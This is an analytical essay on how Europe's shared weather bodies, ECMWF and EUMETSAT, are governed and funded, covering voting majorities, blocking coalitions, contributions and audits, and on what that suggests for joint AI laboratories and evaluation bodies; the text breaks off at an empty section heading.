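# What Europe's shared weather organisations can teach joint AI laboratories and evaluation bodies

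## Why European states pooled weather forecasting, and why AI planners might study it

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the European Organisation for the Exploitation of Meteorological Satellites (EUMETSAT) are treaty organisations that European states pay for and govern together. ECMWF runs a supercomputer and produces global weather forecasts, while EUMETSAT runs weather satellites. Their main users are national weather services, public institutes such as Météo-France and the UK Met Office that issue forecasts and warnings in each country.

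In both organisations, several states buy expensive equipment together, hire one international staff to run it, and share the output. Both have lasted for decades this way, and some governments and researchers now want the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. Whether it would work for AI depends a good deal on why it worked for weather, and the reasons are partly technical.

### How a computer forecast works

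A forecast starts with measurements of wind, temperature, humidity and cloud from satellites, ground stations, radars, balloons and aircraft. ECMWF collects about 800 million observations a day and feeds about 60 million of them into its physics-based model, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Because these observations still leave gaps, forecasters take the previous short-range forecast and correct it with the new measurements, a step called data assimilation. Andy Brown, then ECMWF's research director, described the aim in Physics World's *European centre celebrates 50 years at the forefront of weather forecasting* (2025) as the best possible three-dimensional picture of the current atmosphere.

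The computer then runs a model forward from that starting state. The model is a set of equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The computer solves them at the points of a grid that covers the Earth, advances a few minutes, and solves them again, until it reaches the last day of the forecast. The amount of computation depends largely on the grid spacing. Halving the distance between points quadruples the number of columns of air, and the time steps must shrink as well, so the computation grows about eightfold. Lopez and Rodwell report in *Forty years of medium-range forecasting* that ECMWF's first operational model had points 210 km apart and 15 vertical levels. The points are now 9 km apart, which means more than 500 times as many columns.

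Small errors in a weather model's starting state grow as the model runs. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and look at the spread. If a storm reaches the coast in 40 of 51 runs, the chance of that happening is roughly four in five. ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble on 24 November 1992, and the machine-learning ensemble it launched in 2025 has 51 forecasts.

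"Medium-range" has no sharp definition. Lopez and Rodwell describe the original goal as useful forecasts beyond two to three days. The first forecasts ran to ten days, though ECMWF sent only the first seven days to its members. The European Meteorological Society's *ECMWF* page now puts the horizon at 15 days. The range matters politically because longer forecasts need more computing. A weather service can forecast tomorrow's rain with a model of its own region, but a forecast for next week needs a model that runs for longer and covers the globe, because Europe's weather that week may start over the Pacific.

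Forecasts have improved slowly and steadily. Brown's rule of thumb is that they gain a day a decade, so a five-day forecast now is as good as a three-day forecast was 20 years ago.

### A computer that no weather service could afford

Politicians pushed for a European weather centre before meteorologists did. *ECMWF*, a set of research notes by michalbrennek that draws on the standard history of the Centre, traces the push to October 1967, when ministers of the European Economic Community named meteorology as one of six fields for scientific cooperation. An expert group under the German meteorologist E. Süssenberger then spent eighteen months surveying the national services, and its report of April 1969 recommended a joint computing centre. The services could afford the computers they needed for short-range forecasting, but medium-range forecasting required roughly ten times the computing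 power, which none of them could afford.

In 1971 the project moved from the Community to COST, a looser framework for scientific cooperation, which let in three non-members, Sweden, Switzerland and Spain. Senior representatives of 14 states considered a first draft of the treaty that December, according to ECMWF's *History*. The states signed it in 1973 and it came into force on 1 November 1975. Britain won the contest to host the Centre with a site at Reading, close to the Met Office and a university with a meteorology department.

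The states gave their reason for pooling forecasting in the preamble to ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005): to improve medium-range forecasts, "resources on a scale exceeding those normally practicable at national level are needed". The same clause appears in the original treaty, whose English text is included in Otvoreni parlament's *Zakon o potvrđivanju Originalne konvencije 1975 o osnivanju Evropskog centra za srednjoročne* (2014), a Serbian ratification law. Britain, France and Germany all ran large computers for their own weather services in the 1970s, but they joined because those machines were too small for medium-range forecasting.

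The amended preamble also mentions the benefit to Europe's data-processing industry, so the treaty includes an industrial aim as well as scientific ones. The first machines, however, were American. ECMWF's scientists developed their model on a Control Data 6600 from 1976 to 1978, and the Centre's own first supercomputer, a Cray-1, arrived on 24 October 1978, according to Tiki-Toki's *ECMWF History* timeline. The first operational forecast followed on 1 August 1979. ECMWF later recounted that the Met Office brought over the day's observations on magnetic tape, and that the computer system failed that evening. The operators restarted the Cray with a different version of its operating system and got the forecast out.

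By 1979, nearly twelve years had passed since the ministers' 1967 resolution. The physics of the atmosphere had not changed, and a ten-day forecast was needed as much as before. Planners of a joint AI project cannot count on such stability, so a specification for an AI system written twelve years before delivery would be out of date.

### Satellites that already worked

EUMETSAT began differently. In 1972 the European Space Research Organisation adopted Meteosat as Europe's first weather satellite programme. Three years later it merged into the new European Space Agency (ESA), which developed the first Meteosats (EUMETSAT, *Our history*, 2026). But a space agency exists to develop new technology, while a weather service needs the same pictures every day for decades, with a replacement ready when a satellite wears out.

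ESA was the driving force behind creating a separate body, EUMETSAT, to do this, and after EUMETSAT's foundation handed it full responsibility for the operational Meteosat programme, according to Balogh and Valabrega's *EUMETSAT International Cooperation Activities*. Sixteen states founded EUMETSAT, which counts its age from 19 June 1986, when its Convention came into force (EUMETSAT, 2026). The Convention's original text, in the United Nations Treaty Series, obliges the organisation to provide for "operational continuation of the programmes that have proved technically successful and cost-effective". Although it already had legal responsibility, EUMETSAT took over day-to-day operation of the satellites only in late 1995, after a handover of several months in which its new team trained on the systems through the summer (SatNews, 2015).

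ECMWF's founding states paid to create a capability that did not yet exist, whereas EUMETSAT's paid to continue a satellite system that engineers had already shown to work. An AI consortium could take either route. EUMETSAT's carries less technical risk, but it requires another organisation to have built the system first and to be willing to hand it over. ESA was willing, and it stayed involved. Balogh and Valabrega (2006) describe ESA as the agency that develops and procures EUMETSAT's main satellites, while EUMETSAT looks after the ground systems. EUMETSAT's members typically paid 80% of development costs and all operating costs.

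Celeste Saulo, head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, stressed in WMO's *EUMETSAT 40th anniversary* (2026) that EUMETSAT began as a political decision. Saulo started her career in Argentina, where forecasters relied on satellite data that the United States shared freely. Europe could also have gone on relying on others, so none of this was technically inevitable.

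### Who makes what, and how large they are

EUMETSAT produces images and measurements. Four Meteosat satellites stay above fixed points on the equator and track storms as they develop. Two Metop satellites orbit over the poles at lower altitude and supply the data that matter most for forecasts up to ten days ahead. ECMWF turns observations into global forecasts four times a day. The national weather services receive the satellite data and the global forecasts, and prepare forecasts for the public, airlines and civil protection agencies. They also get access to ECMWF's archive and some of its computing facilities, according to ECMWF's *Member States* page.

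ECMWF and EUMETSAT have worked together formally since an exchange of letters in May 1988, and ECMWF uses EUMETSAT's data every day. An AlphaGalileo press release, *At 40, EUMETSAT leads the next generation of Europe’s weather and climate*, gives EUMETSAT's figure that more than 95% of the observations used in computer forecasts come from satellites, including those run by other agencies. ECMWF uses around 90 satellite instruments, many of which belong to other agencies, so without EUMETSAT its forecasts would be less accurate, but it would still have other satellite data.

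EUMETSAT needs forecasting centres in turn, because much of what its satellites measure is radiation, which helps predict next week's weather only after it is fed into a forecasting model. Saulo gave the example of three-day forecasts, which in 1998 were only as good for the Southern Hemisphere as they had been for the Northern Hemisphere in 1985, because there were too few observations over the southern oceans. The gap began to close this century, mainly because forecasting centres learned to make better use of satellite readings.

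| | ECMWF | EUMETSAT |
|---|---|---|
| States | 23 Member States, 12 Co-operating States | 30 Member States |
| Staff | 578 (2025) | 638, and about as many contractors (2024) |
| Sites | Reading (305 staff), Bonn (222), Bologna (51) | Darmstadt |
| Total for 2024 | £189.2 million revenue | €763.2 million expenditure budget |
| Contributions from states, 2024 | £62.7 million | €506.0 million |

A Member State is a full party to the treaty and votes in the Council, the governing body, which appoints the Director-General who runs the organisation. A Co-operating State pays less, receives some of the services and has no vote. The two financial totals come from ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* and EUMETSAT's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and are not quite comparable because one is income and the other is planned spending.

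The states provide only a third of ECMWF's revenue. Outside funders provided more, £82.3 million, and they include the European Union, for which ECMWF runs climate and air-quality services. EUMETSAT relies more on its members and has far more hardware to pay for. Two new generations of satellites took €473 million of its 2024 budget. ECMWF spent £23.6 million on computing that year, so its shared supercomputer is cheap compared with the satellites.

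### What would have to be true for AI

"A European ECMWF for AI" could mean two quite different things. A joint AI laboratory would be a body through which several states build AI models together. A joint evaluation body would be one through which several states test AI models, usually models that somebody else has built, to find out for instance whether they can help a criminal break into a power grid. The weather organisations are a better guide to one or the other depending on which of these premises is at issue:

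1. The work needs equipment that most states cannot sensibly buy alone, and one installation can serve them all.
2. The states want the same product from it.
3. Each state has users who are ready to put the product to work.
4. The states have little reason to compete over the result.

Of these reasons, cost seems the most likely to apply to AI, though less strongly than it did to weather forecasting. The expert group of 1969 saw no way for any one service to make medium-range forecasts by itself, whereas a government that wants an AI model today can rent one from a company or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run. A joint laboratory would still need expensive equipment. Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so ECMWF's budget is no guide to the sum required. The laboratory would also have to offer something better than what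 is already on sale, or something safer from being cut off. An evaluation body needs much less hardware, but it is short of skilled testers and access to the models. States might well pool their efforts for those reasons, but they are not the reasons given in ECMWF's preamble.

It is more doubtful that governments could share an AI model as they share a forecast. Forecasters in Lisbon and Helsinki can take their ten-day forecasts from the same global run, and ten days later anyone can check both against the weather. An AI model serves many purposes at once, and governments disagree about whether it should have military uses, which languages should come first, what it should refuse to do, and whether to publish its parameters. Test results are more like forecasts, because a finding that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is equally true in every country.

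National weather services existed long before ECMWF. Under its Convention, one of each state's two Council representatives should come from the national weather service, so the Centre's governors include people who depend on its output daily. Most countries have no equivalent institute for AI. A few have set up public bodies that test advanced models, and these would be natural customers and overseers for a joint evaluation body. A joint laboratory's users would be ministries, universities and companies, with no obvious body to represent them.

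Weather forecasting differs most from AI in how much states compete over it. One country can use a forecast without making it less useful to its neighbours, and meteorologists share data across political divides that stop most other cooperation. In 2024 EUMETSAT and the China Meteorological Administration extended their 1998 data exchange agreement for another five years. It is hard to imagine a European AI laboratory agreeing to share its best model in the same way. There is some rivalry in weather forecasting too. Several states bid against Britain to host ECMWF, and the Centre earned £12.6 million from selling forecasts and data in 2024. But a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, can write software, find security holes and earn a great deal of money, so a state that has one before its neighbours gains an advantage until they catch up. A member of a joint laboratory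 that already had a strong AI company would also be funding that company's competitor.

An evaluation body avoids much of this, since a warning about a dangerous model is just as useful when thirty governments hear it. But if its national champion fails a test, a government may not want the others to see the result. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish, so the body could not share all its results as openly as weather data is now shared.

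An evaluation body would also face a difficulty that ECMWF never did, because the companies supplying it with models could be harmed by the results. The agencies that supply ECMWF with observations want it to use them, because better forecasts justify the cost of their satellites.

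## How the councils vote and who runs the organisations

Luxembourg and Germany have one vote each in ECMWF's Council, although Germany pays many times as much. For most decisions about money, the founders therefore made the Council count both the number of states in favour and how much those states contribute. Counting only states would let many small countries spend the large ones' money, while counting only contributions would let four countries run the Centre without the others' agreement.

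### Four kinds of majority

Under Article 6 of ECMWF's Convention, the Council needs unanimity to admit or expel a state, dissolve the Centre, move its headquarters or make an agreement with a non-member state. The Director-General needs a unanimous vote even to open talks with a non-member. Only votes for and against count, so a state with doubts can abstain without blocking the decision. Delegates can also vote without meeting. In 2011 the Council approved the accession of Iceland, Slovenia and Croatia by post, according to ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* page.

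The most expensive decisions need a double two-thirds majority, meaning that two-thirds of the states must vote in favour and that those states must together pay at least two-thirds of the contributions. These decisions include the annual budget, the four-year programme of activities and large purchases of equipment or buildings. The policy on who may receive the Centre's forecasts needs the same majority.

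The Council can appoint or dismiss the Director-General, adopt the long-term strategy and set the scale of contributions with the votes of two-thirds of the states, regardless of how much each contributes. The scale fixes each state's share of the budget. The largest contributors have no extra say over it, but the treaty ties it to national income, which leaves little to bargain over. All other decisions, including the election of the Council's President, need only a simple majority.

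Until 2010 a two-thirds majority alone could also adopt the programme of activities, so small states could approve work that the main contributors disliked, though not the budget for it. The amendment that changed this rule, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amending Protocol* (2006), took most of a decade. Members discussed changes to the treaty through 2002 and 2003, Norway submitted a draft in February 2004, and Spain followed in July with a proposal on languages. The Council adopted the package unanimously in April 2005, but it came into force only in June 2010 because every Member State first had to accept it in writing. An AI consortium that writes its voting rules into a treaty should expect similar delays when changing them.

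### Who can block a decision

Under the Council's rules of procedure, ECMWF's *Règlement intérieur du Conseil* (2013), a proposal has a double two-thirds majority if the states voting for it number at least twice those voting against and pay at least twice as much. Opponents can therefore block a proposal if they have more than a third of the votes or pay more than a third of the money.

The annex to the Convention has a provisional scale for the 19 states that helped draft it. It was meant only to determine when enough states had ratified, but it makes a good worked example. Germany's share was 21.12%, France's 19.75%, the United Kingdom's 16.66% and Italy's 11.75%. The other 15 states had 30.72% between them. The table assumes that all 19 vote.

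| States voting against | Their share of contributions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21.12% | Passes |
| Germany and France | 40.87% | Blocked |
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 37.78% | Blocked |
| France and the United Kingdom | 36.41% | Blocked |
| Germany and Italy | 32.87% | Passes |
| Germany, Italy and Ireland | 33.37% | Blocked |
| The seven smallest payers | 6.97% | Blocked |

No state can block a decision alone. Germany and Italy together come very close, since the other 17 states pay 67.13% of the contributions and need 65.74% to pass a decision. With Ireland, which pays half a per cent, the two could block it, but Luxembourg's 0.12% would not be enough.

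The seven smallest payers, Luxembourg, Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Finland, Norway and Yugoslavia, could together block a budget of which they paid less than 7%. Passing it against seven opponents would have taken 14 supporters, and only 12 other states remained. The four largest payers provided 69.28% of the contributions, which was enough money, but they still needed nine smaller states to reach 13 votes.

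Abstentions can change these results, because an abstaining state drops out of both counts. If Germany and Italy vote against a proposal and Belgium, with 3.25%, abstains, the supporters' share falls to 63.88%, below the 65.74% they need, and the proposal fails. A government can therefore help defeat a popular project without openly opposing it. The Council normally meets in private, and any two delegations can demand a secret ballot.

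Both counts have shifted since the 1970s. ECMWF now has 23 Member States, so it takes eight to block a decision by number. The Council must also adopt a new scale of contributions every three years. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also charges its members largely by national income, so its scale is a rough guide to ECMWF's current weights. CERN's 2026 shares are 20.44% for Germany, 15.07% for the United Kingdom, 12.96% for France and 9.64% for Italy. On those figures, Germany and the United Kingdom could still block a decision (35.52%), but France and the United Kingdom could not (28.04%). Germany and France would have 33.40%, which is too close to the blocking threshold to assume the same result at ECMWF, because CERN's members include Poland and Israel while ECMWF's include Türkiye and Ireland.

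If a budget is blocked and the year begins without one, the Director-General may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, and the states must keep paying. The Centre would continue its forecasts but could not start anything new. When several budgets are proposed, the President puts the highest to the vote first.

### EUMETSAT's programmes: hard to start, easy to continue

EUMETSAT also gives each state one vote but requires the widest agreement at a different point. The table compares the two treaties, using the text in EUMETSAT's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (2017).

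| Decision | ECMWF | EUMETSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a state | Unanimity | Unanimity |
| Adopting the main programme | Double two-thirds | Unanimity |
| Annual budget | Double two-thirds | Two-thirds of contributions, half of the states |
| Policy on distributing data | Double two-thirds | Double two-thirds, for mandatory programmes |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds of the states | Two-thirds of the states |
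| Approving senior appointments | Simple majority | Simple majority |

EUMETSAT's main satellites belong to mandatory programmes, which every member state must join and pay for. Any state can veto such a programme before it starts. After that, annual budgets pass if at least half of the states vote in favour and those states provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. The same majority can approve cost overruns of up to 10%, but larger overruns again need unanimity. A government that changes its mind therefore cannot easily cut off funding once the satellites are on order. This matters for long programmes such as the second generation of polar satellites, which is to supply observations from 2021 to 2042.

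Unanimous agreement takes time. In June 2010 all members approved the texts for a new generation of Meteosat satellites, but SatNews reported that Germany and Portugal voted yes "ad referendum", meaning that their governments still had to confirm the vote. By then, only 14 states had confirmed their support for the programme itself. SpaceNews reported that the approval process for the new polar satellites had ended after all 30 members made firm commitments.

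States that want something extra can set up an optional programme. The interested states adopt a declaration by a two-thirds majority, and two-thirds of the states in the full Council must confirm that the plan fits EUMETSAT's purpose. The programme starts once a third of all member states have signed and their subscriptions cover 90% of the cost. In June 2015, subscriptions to the Jason-CS programme for measuring the oceans covered 77.83% of its cost, according to SatNews, so it could not start yet.

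Once an optional programme is running, a decision needs the support of states that provide two-thirds of the contributions but make up only one-third of the participants. The treaty limits any one state's voting weight to 30%, however much it pays. A state paying 40% could otherwise veto every measure alone. Under the limit, it should need at least one ally, provided the other states' weights are scaled up to fill the remaining 70%, but the article does not specify this scaling.

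ECMWF also has optional programmes, but every Member State takes part in them unless it formally declares that it will not. These programmes are very small, and ECMWF spent about £412,000 on them in 2024, according to its accounts.

### The Director-General and the staff

ECMWF's Director-General serves for up to five years at a time, and the Council can renew the appointment more than once. Florian Pappenberger took up the post in January 2026. The Director-General has no vote in the Council but controls much of what it votes on, because the Director-General must first propose the programme of activities, the long-term strategy and any major purchase of equipment. The Council can reject these proposals, but on a strict reading of the treaty it cannot buy a supercomputer that the Director-General has not proposed.

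EUMETSAT's Director-General is weaker on paper and must "act on the instructions of the Council". In either organisation, two-thirds of the states can dismiss the chief executive. That vote gives no extra weight to states that pay more, so four governments could not remove a Director-General by themselves. They could still make the job very hard by blocking budgets.

EUMETSAT's *Convention* (2001) and ECMWF's protect staff from national pressure in nearly identical words. No government may reserve a post for its own nationals, and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government. In return, the states promise to respect the staff's international role. ECMWF's employees come from more than 30 countries.

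The weak spot is secondment, which lets both organisations borrow staff from national agencies for a fixed period. At ECMWF, seconded staff work under the Director-General's authority, but they may expect to return to an agency that controls the rest of their careers. In weather forecasting this does little harm and spreads useful skills. In a joint AI laboratory, a seconded engineer could take home training methods that the laboratory meant to keep secret, and a ban on taking instructions would not prevent this.

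An external auditor also checks ECMWF's finances. Under its *Financial Regulations*, the Centre looks for this auditor among the national audit offices of its Member and Co-operating States. An auditor serves for up to four years and may normally serve a second term. The Turkish Court of Accounts is the auditor for 2024 to 2027. An advisory committee checks the science, but no comparable outside body does.

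### Where expert advice comes from

ECMWF's Scientific Advisory Committee has twelve members, drawn from the Member States' scientists, who serve in a personal capacity and not as government representatives. The *Rules of Procedure of the Scientific Advisory Committee* (2024) give them four-year terms, with a quarter of the seats changing each year and a limit of two terms in a row. The committee gives its opinion on the Director-General's draft programme of activities before the Council votes on it, and also comments on the results.

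The committee's independence is limited because the Director-General draws up the list of candidates from which the Council chooses members, and so helps select the people who will review the Director-General's plans. Its reach is also limited, because it normally meets only once a year and its opinions do not bind the Council. That is probably enough for weather forecasting, where a bad scientific choice shows up in the forecast scores. A committee that had to judge whether a new AI model was safe would need to meet far more often, and before the decision was made.

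Other committees represent states. The four largest payers have permanent seats on ECMWF's Finance Committee, and the remaining members share one seat for every five of them. With 23 Member States that makes about four shared seats, so the largest payers hold about half the committee. It advises on all financial questions and can exercise powers that the Council delegates to it. According to ECMWF's *Terms of Reference of the Policy Advisory Committee* (2020), any state may send a representative to that committee, so it is a useful place to test a compromise before the Council meets. ECMWF's *Governance* page also lists a technical committee, whose work includes the computer system, and a committee through which the Co-operating States can comment on the programme and budget.

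EUMETSAT takes its scientific advice from national delegates. Its Scientific and Technical Group has one member per interested state, according to EUMETSAT (2020), and may also invite specialists. The delegates know what their own weather services need from a satellite. But a delegate who thinks a programme is a mistake has to say so while representing a government that may want it.

### Buying a large cluster

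If a joint AI laboratory under ECMWF's rules wanted a large cluster (thousands of AI chips wired together to train a model), the Director-General would propose the purchase and the Council would have to approve it by a double two-thirds majority. The budget would need the same majority. If the cluster exceeded the spending ceiling in the four-year programme, raising the ceiling would need that majority too, so the same opponents could try to stop the purchase at each vote.

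ECMWF has replaced its supercomputers many times under such rules, but its members were usually renewing something they already used, at a cost they roughly knew. Buying an AI cluster could multiply the laboratory's budget in a single year. Eight small states that would rather fund their own universities could block the purchase, even though the eight smallest payers in ECMWF probably contribute less than a twentieth of the total. Two large states that wanted the machine on their own territory could also block it.

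Delay would harm a joint AI laboratory more than it harms ECMWF. ECMWF's Council meets twice a year. A rejected proposal cannot return for twelve months unless members agree to reopen it by the majority it originally needed. In urgent cases members can vote by post within 30 days, but if too few reply, the proposal fails. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a laboratory that lost one vote on new hardware could spend the following year training on machines its competitors had already replaced.

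EUMETSAT's rules for mandatory programmes would suit an AI laboratory less well than ECMWF's. Every state would have to agree to the cluster and to any later change to the detailed programme definition. Requiring unanimity works for satellites, because their design should stay fixed for years. An AI laboratory would want to change its plans every few months, which is easier under ECMWF's four-year programme because the Council updates it annually.

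The optional route is more promising. In a laboratory with 23 members, eight could go ahead once they had subscribed 90% of the money. They would not have to wait for reluctant states, which would not have to pay. The drawback is that the consortium would have two classes of member. Under EUMETSAT's treaty, the participants in an optional programme also decide who gets its data. If an AI laboratory adopted the same rule, the eight states that paid for a computing cluster would decide who could use the models trained on it.

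### Releasing a model

A decision to publish a model's parameters would probably fall under ECMWF's rule on distribution policy, which requires a double two-thirds majority. The advantage of this rule is that more than a third of the members could block a release. However, the treaty requires the vote for a policy, which can cover many models. Once the Council had voted for a general policy of openness, the Director-General could reasonably treat each new model as a routine application of it, and the Council might never vote on the one model that worried its members.

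Reversing the policy would take another double two-thirds majority. A high threshold protects whatever rule is already in force, whether cautious or open, so 14 of 23 governments could want to stop a release and still lose. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a large majority to release a model and a small one to hold it back. Releasing a model's parameters can't be undone by a later vote, because anyone can copy them once they are published. Weather organisations don't need such a rule, because a forecast is worthless within weeks and publishing it rarely hurts anyone.

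EUMETSAT's rules for optional programmes would make release much easier. If nine states had paid for a model, three of them could publish it over the objections of the other six, provided the three accounted for two-thirds of the weighted contributions.

Even if a joint AI laboratory decided not to publish a model, it might not be able to keep the model contained. ECMWF's Convention gives each Member State a free licence to use the Centre's computer programs for its own weather forecasting. If the laboratory copied that clause, 23 governments could claim the parameters of every model it built, and the models' security would depend on the least careful government. To keep a model under control, the laboratory would have to let members use it on the laboratory's own machines without giving them a copy.

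### Whether the experts would stay in charge

Weather experts run ECMWF's Council largely because governments let them. ECMWF's *Council* page describes the weather service's seat in each delegation as compulsory, but the treaty uses the word "should" and sets no requirement for the other seat. Penny Endersby, head of the UK Met Office, was Council President until December 2025, when Roar Skålin, head of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, took over. But a government can tell any of its delegates how to vote.

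The weather councils have dealt with politics before. In 2001 ECMWF's Council had to resolve that the Socialist Federal Republic of Yugoslavia was no longer a party to the treaty. The German and Portuguese delegates who voted "ad referendum" in 2010 could not commit their governments to an expensive satellite programme, even if they strongly supported it. Some weather experts are also military officers. SatNews reported that General Massimo Capaldo, who headed the Italian meteorological department, chaired EUMETSAT's Council in 2009.

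I expect the same thing to happen faster in AI, without anyone having to amend a treaty. Once a joint laboratory had a model with military uses or great commercial value, ministers would send officials from defence or economic ministries, or give the experts strict instructions. The rules that protect the staff would still apply, and the Director-General would still write the proposals. Those protections would help to keep the technical work honest, but they would not determine who received the model.

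Experts may not be the right people to decide that anyway. Meteorologists should choose the grid spacing for a forecast and engineers should choose the chips for a cluster, but whether to publish a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers is partly a question about how much risk the public should bear. Elected governments have a better claim to answer it. EUMETSAT's treaty separates technical questions from financial ones to some extent. Two-thirds of the states can set the technical specifications of the mandatory satellites, regardless of how much each contributes, while the programme needs every state's consent. An AI consortium could similarly separate decisions about building a model from decisions about releasing it.

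Expert control is easier to defend and more important for a joint evaluation body, since a test result loses its value if a minister can change it. But few countries have an institute that tests AI models, so most delegates on the body's council would come from ministries.

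## Who pays, and what happens when a state joins, defaults or leaves

Once ECMWF's Council adopts a budget, every Member State must pay its share, even if it voted against. The Council votes on the total, and a formula in the treaty sets each state's share.

### A bill based on national income

Under ECMWF's Convention, each state's share depends on its gross national income, the total that its residents and companies earn in a year. For each three-year scale, the Council uses the average of the latest three years for which statistics are available. According to ECMWF's financial regulations, the figures come from the EU's statistical office where possible, and otherwise from the World Bank or the OECD, so governments cannot pick the statistics that suit them.

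Averaging makes the bills predictable but slow to adjust. A country in a deep recession may wait several years for a lower bill. Two-thirds of the states can vote to reduce a contribution temporarily, and the Convention gives low income per head as one reason. The budget must still balance, so the money then has to come from elsewhere.

To give an idea of the sums involved, Germany owes CERN 251.9 million Swiss francs in 2026 and Estonia owes 2.1 million. The table applies CERN's percentages to what the two weather organisations received from states in 2024. According to Wikiwand, EUMETSAT also charges for its mandatory programmes in proportion to national income. The table's figures are only estimates, because the three organisations have different members and states can stay out of EUMETSAT's optional programmes.

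| State | Share on CERN's scale | Estimate for ECMWF | Estimate for EUMETSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | £12.8 million | €103 million |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | £9.4 million | €76 million |
| France | 12.96% | £8.1 million | €66 million |
| Italy | 9.64% | £6.0 million | €49 million |
| Estonia | 0.17% | £0.1 million | €0.9 million |

On these figures, Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, one of the smallest payers. But even Germany's contribution to ECMWF is less than the £14.9 million the Centre spent on hiring and leasing computers in 2024. A large government can easily keep paying that much.

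### Where ECMWF's money comes from

ECMWF's accounts for 2024 show that the states provide only about a third of its revenue. The rest includes funding from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, and Destination Earth, an EU project to build detailed computer simulations of the planet.

| Source | £ million | Share without staff tax |
|---|---|---|
| Member and Co-operating States | 62.7 | 36% |
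| EU: Copernicus | 40.6 | 24% |
| EU: Destination Earth | 30.0 | 17% |
| Other externally funded work | 11.7 | 7% |
| Sales of forecasts and data | 12.6 | 7% |
| Other operating revenue | 15.0 | 9% |
| Tax on staff salaries | 16.6 | |
| Total | 189.2 | |

The Centre taxes its own employees' salaries and keeps the money, so the same £16.6 million appears as both income and spending. Without that amount, the two EU programmes provided 41% of revenue. The states provided 69% of the £90.3 million received for core activities, which exclude the EU programmes and other outside projects. ECMWF's *Member States* page describes the budget as funded "primarily" by the states, which is true only of the core activities.

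ECMWF passes much of the EU's money on to outside contractors, paying them £41.4 million of it in 2024. By 2025 ECMWF had 319 contractors and subcontractors for Copernicus and 105 for Destination Earth, according to its annual report.

If both programmes ended, ECMWF would lose £70.7 million in revenue but save £63.6 million in direct costs. The remaining £7.0 million helps to pay for shared support such as administration, and the states would have to raise their contributions by about 11% to replace it. ECMWF could survive that, but it would have to find other work for many of its staff or dismiss them. The EU programmes accounted for 29% of salary costs in 2024, and the auditors describe the Bonn office as focused on EU projects.

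### What the EU's money does to the Council's control

The EU has no vote in ECMWF's Council. Under the Convention, the Council must approve work for an outside funder by a double two-thirds majority, and the funder must bear the cost, so the members should not have to subsidise it.

The Council has less control over externally funded programmes once they are under way. In the core budget, the Director-General needs the Finance Committee's consent to move more than £1 million from one main heading to another. The financial regulations set no such limit within an externally funded programme, and spending can exceed the programme's budget if its income does too. This is sensible, because the EU decides what it is buying, but it means the Council supervises about half of ECMWF's activity less closely than the rest.

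The EU's money also influences where the Centre grows. Between 2023 and 2024, contributions from states rose by 0.3%, while externally funded revenue rose by 16%. The Council can still refuse a new EU programme, but refusing becomes harder when hundreds of jobs depend on the relationship. The current Copernicus agreement ends in 2028. The Destination Earth agreement covers the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget period, and the EU commits the money in phases of about two years.

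Seventeen of ECMWF's 23 Member States belong to the EU, which gives them more than two-thirds of the votes if they agree. The other six, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, have no vote on the budget of the EU, ECMWF's largest outside funder. They have gained from EU funding so far, because it helps to pay for staff and facilities that they use too. They would have more reason to object if the EU asked for something that served its own policies at the expense of better forecasts.

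### Spending limits and audits

ECMWF's four-year programme sets a ceiling on spending and estimates each year's cost. Finance ministries therefore know roughly what they will owe, and the Director-General can sign contracts that last longer than one budget. Contracts for goods or services worth more than £2 million normally also need the Council's approval.

A fixed ceiling causes difficulties when prices change. ECMWF spent £9.0 million on water, gas and electricity in 2023 and £6.7 million in 2024. It budgets in sterling but receives most of its outside income in euros, and it lost £1.1 million on exchange rates in 2024.

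Surpluses let the Centre pay for some new work without members having to contribute more. In 2023 the Council put £8.365 million from the previous year's surplus into a four-year project to speed up machine learning. The Centre finished 2024 with £7.9 million in cash left over, which the Council could return to the states or spend. But the machine learning project cost only about £2 million a year, and a laboratory cannot count on having a surplus whenever a new technology appears.

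The Norwegian auditor general's office was ECMWF's external auditor before the Turkish Court of Accounts, and it signed the audit in ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account for 2020* (2021). The auditors may enter all the premises, inspect the records and question the Director-General. They check whether ECMWF spent money lawfully and managed it soundly, and must point out any transaction whose "regularity or advisability" they doubt. Their report goes to the Council with the Director-General's replies.

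The Turkish auditors found that the 2024 accounts gave a fair picture and recommended improvements. Such an audit is a serious check on ECMWF's finances, but an AI laboratory's members could not learn from one whether a model was safe. Accountants can confirm that the laboratory paid a fair price for 10,000 chips without knowing what it trained on them.

One of ECMWF's internal rules would be worth copying for other purposes, because it lets the Director-General overrule an objection but not hide it. The head of finance must refuse any transaction that breaks the financial regulations and give the reasons in writing. The Director-General can overrule the refusal unless the doubt is about whether the budget has enough money. To do so, the Director-General must also give written reasons and inform the Finance Committee and the auditors.

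### Paying for a generation of satellites

EUMETSAT's members have to plan much further ahead, because a satellite programme can last for decades and costs most while industry is building the hardware. Once they have unanimously approved a mandatory programme, the rule on overruns limits how much more they may have to pay. Suppose the members approve a satellite generation with a ceiling of €3 billion. If it costs €3.3 billion, an overrun of 10%, the same majority that passes annual budgets can approve the extra money. If it costs €3.4 billion, every state must agree. By then, though, a state that refuses may be left with half-built satellites, which weakens its veto.

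Optional programmes protect unwilling states better, but the participants pay more. The *Funding* page of EUMETNET, a network of European weather services that also shares costs by national income, describes a similar division between mandatory and optional programmes. If only Germany, France and Estonia joined a programme and split its cost by national income, Germany would pay about 61%. In EUMETSAT, where no participant's voting weight can exceed 30%, Germany's voting weight would be far below its share of the cost. A rich state might reasonably prefer to run such a project alone.

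### Joining late and paying late

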